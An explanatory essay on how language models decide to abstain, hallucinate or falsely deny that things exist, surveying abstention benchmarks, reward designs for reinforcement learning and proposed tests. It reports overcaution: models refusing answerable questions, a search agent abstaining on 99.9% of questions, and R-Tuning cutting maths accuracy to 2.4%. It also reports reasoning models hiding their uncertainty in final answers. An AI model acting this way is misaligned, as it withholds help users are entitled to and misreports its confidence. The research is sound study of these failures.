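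The trade-off does not always hold, though. Claude 3 Sonnet refused far more answerable questions than Qwen 2.5 14B and still accepted more invented things. Some refusals were also unrelated to what the model knew. The Gemma models, for example, refused to discuss both real and invented medicines.

All these models date from 2024 and had no search tool, so the percentages do not describe current assistants.

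### Does reasoning training make abstention worse?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 collections of questions, including over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on false premises, concern events after the training cutoff or lack necessary details. One is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given.

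The researchers compared two models trained to write out long reasoning with the ordinary models they were made from. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often when they should have, even on mathematics and science questions. They often made up the missing details, and in many cases they expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

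Longer reasoning may not be the cause. In *PhantomBench*, the reasoning models also hallucinated more than the others, but GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one (41% against 55% when asked what invented terms meant). This comparison is uncertain because the model often ran out of space before answering at the medium setting, and the researchers counted only finished replies.

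The way developers reward the reasoning is a more likely cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of one open model saved at successive stages of post-training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse when it was rewarded for answers that a program could check. The effect can be large in a search agent. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search, rewarding only exact matches with the correct answer. They tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted from the index. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

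### How a reward sets the threshold for answering

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, software scores them, and the higher-scoring attempts become more likely. To teach the model to abstain, the developer gives "I don't know" its own score.

Let *r* be the reward for a right answer, *w* for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w* from answering. This is more than *a* only when

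*p* > (*a* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the penalties that Kalai and colleagues want to add to tests, but here the scores change the model itself. The developer can also move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining.

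Yang and colleagues prove that a common training formula can cancel out the developer's choice of penalty for wrong answers. The formula subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose two of four attempts abstain and earn 0, and the other two are wrong and earn −0.1. The average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the abstentions get a final score of +1 and the wrong answers get −1. If each wrong answer earned −3 instead of −0.1, the final scores would be the same.

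So when no attempt in a group is right, a tiny penalty for wrong answers pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one does. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%, but it was soon abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. When the researchers left out the division, they could control this threshold again.

### What the training has achieved

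*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Some figures come from combining the published scores.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
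| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The version with a neutral reward for abstaining made fewer than half as many errors as the untrained model and answered more questions correctly. Its rate of correct answers was 3.7 points lower than that of the version trained only for accuracy, but its error rate was 20.1 points lower. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 was a worse tradeoff, since it lowered the error rate by another 3.6 points but lowered the rate of correct answers by 6.1 points.

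On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the neutral version abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. It also reduced errors from 39.8% to 16.5% on questions that name two possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" Of the questions in the study, these are the most similar to asking whether a meme is real, although they don't concern existence.

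Without retrieved documents, the gain came almost entirely from declining to answer more often. Llama's errors on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and its correct answers from 40.1% to 38.7%.

Training a model to abstain can stop it from answering questions it could answer before. An older method, R-Tuning, teaches a model to copy "I don't know" as the answer to questions it previously failed. The same Llama model solved 83.0% of school mathematics problems before training. After Wei and colleagues applied R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. The version trained with their own rewards solved 84.6%.

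Search agents are harder to train, because abstaining immediately is much easier than searching successfully. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. In theory, the model should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, it ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions and got none right. A model that rarely succeeds at first can get the small reward every time by abstaining, and once it stops trying to answer, it no longer learns how to answer correctly.

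Training the model on example searches beforehand prevented this collapse. The researchers then tied the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question, which they estimated from how often an earlier version of the model had answered it correctly. In the best setting, the reward for abstaining was 1 − *p*^0.2, where *p* is the earlier version's success rate on that question. Abstaining earned about 0.45 on a question with a 5% success rate and about 0.04 on one with an 80% success rate. The training program also adjusted these rewards when the model abstained too much or too little overall.

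| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| Adjusted to the question | 53% | 28% | 19% |

The adjusted reward produced about as many errors as the fixed reward of 0.2, and its rate of correct answers was four points higher. But the questions in the three test collections all have answers, so these results only show how the training affected performance on answerable questions. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had erratic effects. When they made up 30% of the data, a model trained from scratch abstained on 52% of the test questions, while one that had first learned from example searches abstained on 2%.

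The researchers also warn that their method could make a model decline to answer most often on subjects it already handles badly, such as minority cultures and less common languages. Users who ask about anything outside the mainstream "might consistently receive 'not enough information' responses". The same would likely apply to questions about niche memes and hobbyists' forums.

*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) went further by training models in how to reach the decision. One copy of the model received hints about whether its memory and the search results were reliable, and a second copy learned to imitate its reasoning without the hints. The training also penalised abstaining on questions that memory or the search results could answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had an "unreliability rate" of 41.2%, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method from the same group and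 69.3% for Search-R1.

That figure is a poor measure of excessive caution, because the researchers calculate unreliability by subtracting both the answer score and the abstention rate from 100%. A model that abstained on every question would have an unreliability rate of zero. They report that abstention stayed low on easier collections, but the main table does not show how many abstentions were mistakes.

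### Training on the same question with and without evidence

If a model learns to abstain whenever a name is unfamiliar, it will fail on new memes however good the search is. It needs to learn to abstain when the evidence is missing. Yang and colleagues found that deleting the evidence for a question raised the abstention rate of the models they examined by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so most of the models' abstentions had little to do with whether the index contained the answer.

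The researchers therefore trained their agent on different versions of the same index. The agent should answer when the index includes the page that answers the question, and abstain when that page has been removed. Other versions contain up to eight reworded copies of a true or false claim. Since the question is the same in every version, the agent can't use an unfamiliar name to predict which reply will earn the reward.

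Eight false copies overturned 58% to 73% of ordinary agents' correct answers, even though the original evidence was still in the index. The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped searching before they reached the original evidence. After the new training, the figure fell to between 29% and 31%. But with eight false copies, the trained agents still found the original evidence in only 26% to 27% of attempts, so they remained vulnerable to repeated false stories like the one Ray found about an invented Google update.

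None of these experiments measured false denials, and they used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions about Wikipedia. They also depend on a known right answer. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) points out that this family of methods, including TruthRL, works on tasks where the training signal can be checked. To train a model on new memes this way, developers would need a steady supply of memes that people had already confirmed as real or invented.

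### Three replies that tests often merge

Many of these results count very different replies as one behaviour. Suppose a user asks, "Who painted the Trolley Heron?"

| Reply | What it claims | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know who made it." | The assistant lacks the information | A search that found no answer |
| "Nobody painted it. The meme uses a photograph." | The question contains a mistake | A source that shows the photograph |
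| "There is no Trolley Heron meme." | The meme does not exist | A complete source, evidence of a hoax, or a search that would almost certainly have found the meme |

If the meme is real, only the last reply is a false denial. The second reply corrects the user and confirms that the meme exists, so a developer who discouraged all corrections to prevent false denials would also discourage replies like this one.

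Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as any reply that doesn't answer directly, including one that points out a problem with the question, so all three replies could count. This is reasonable for their purpose, because any of the three is better than naming a painter. But a higher abstention rate in their test could come from more honest admissions of ignorance or from more flat denials.

Bang and colleagues have the opposite problem. On their answerable questions, they count a reply as a refusal only if the model admits that it lacks information. If the model says that a real thing does not exist, they count the reply as an attempted answer and a hallucination, like a wrong date or name. Their 4% refusal figure for GPT-4o therefore excludes any false denials.

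Even an apparent abstention can imply something false. *PhantomBench* describes replies that decline to give a date or place but take for granted that the thing exists. If an assistant says the date of the invented "Battle for Wagner" is unknown, the user may reasonably conclude that there was a battle. *PhantomBench* also reports that 17% of a sample of 64 abstentions contained false or invented information about related subjects.

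### A test that would catch false denials

A useful test would mix invented things with real ones that are very recent or very obscure. Researchers should collect the real items from group chats, forums and local events rather than a search engine, and keep dated evidence for each. They would also need to add new items regularly, because later models will have the old ones in their training data.

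The invented names should resemble the real ones, since otherwise a model could do well by rejecting anything that sounds odd. Bang and colleagues checked their names with a search engine, but the engine could have missed a small business or a joke with the same name. Inventing the names privately and keeping them off the web would be safer, because once people discuss a made-up meme, as they did with "Linoleum harvest", a search will find pages about it.

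The right reply depends on the evidence, so each item should appear with more than one set of search results. Chandradevan and colleagues used this design for factual questions when they ran each one with its source pages and again without them. For memes, the cases could look like this:

| Item | Search results | Reply that should earn full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Real new meme | Include a page that explains it | An accurate explanation |
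| The same meme | Only irrelevant pages | "I could not find it", with no denial |
| Invented meme | Only irrelevant pages | "I could not find it", with no denial |
| Invented meme | Include its inventor's admission | "It was made up" |
| Paper that a conference never published | The complete official index | "No such paper appeared there" |

A model that always denies, always abstains or always explains would fail several of these rows. A denial based only on irrelevant pages would count as over-closure even if it were true. The researchers could still record which denials were false, since those do the most harm.

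The results should also show whether a model's reply changes when it should. In *ClosureBench*, some questions have the same answer whether or not the records are complete, so a model can ignore completeness and still get a high overall score. Min and colleagues therefore report how often a model answers "no" to both halves of a pair, or "unknown" to both. The same method would identify an assistant that says "I could not find it" even when given the right page.

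The test should report separate rates for fabrications and false denials, so that each developer could weight them by the questions its own users ask. It would also have to be fairly large, because a model that denies 1% of real things would have about a 37% chance of making no false denials on a test with only 100 real items.
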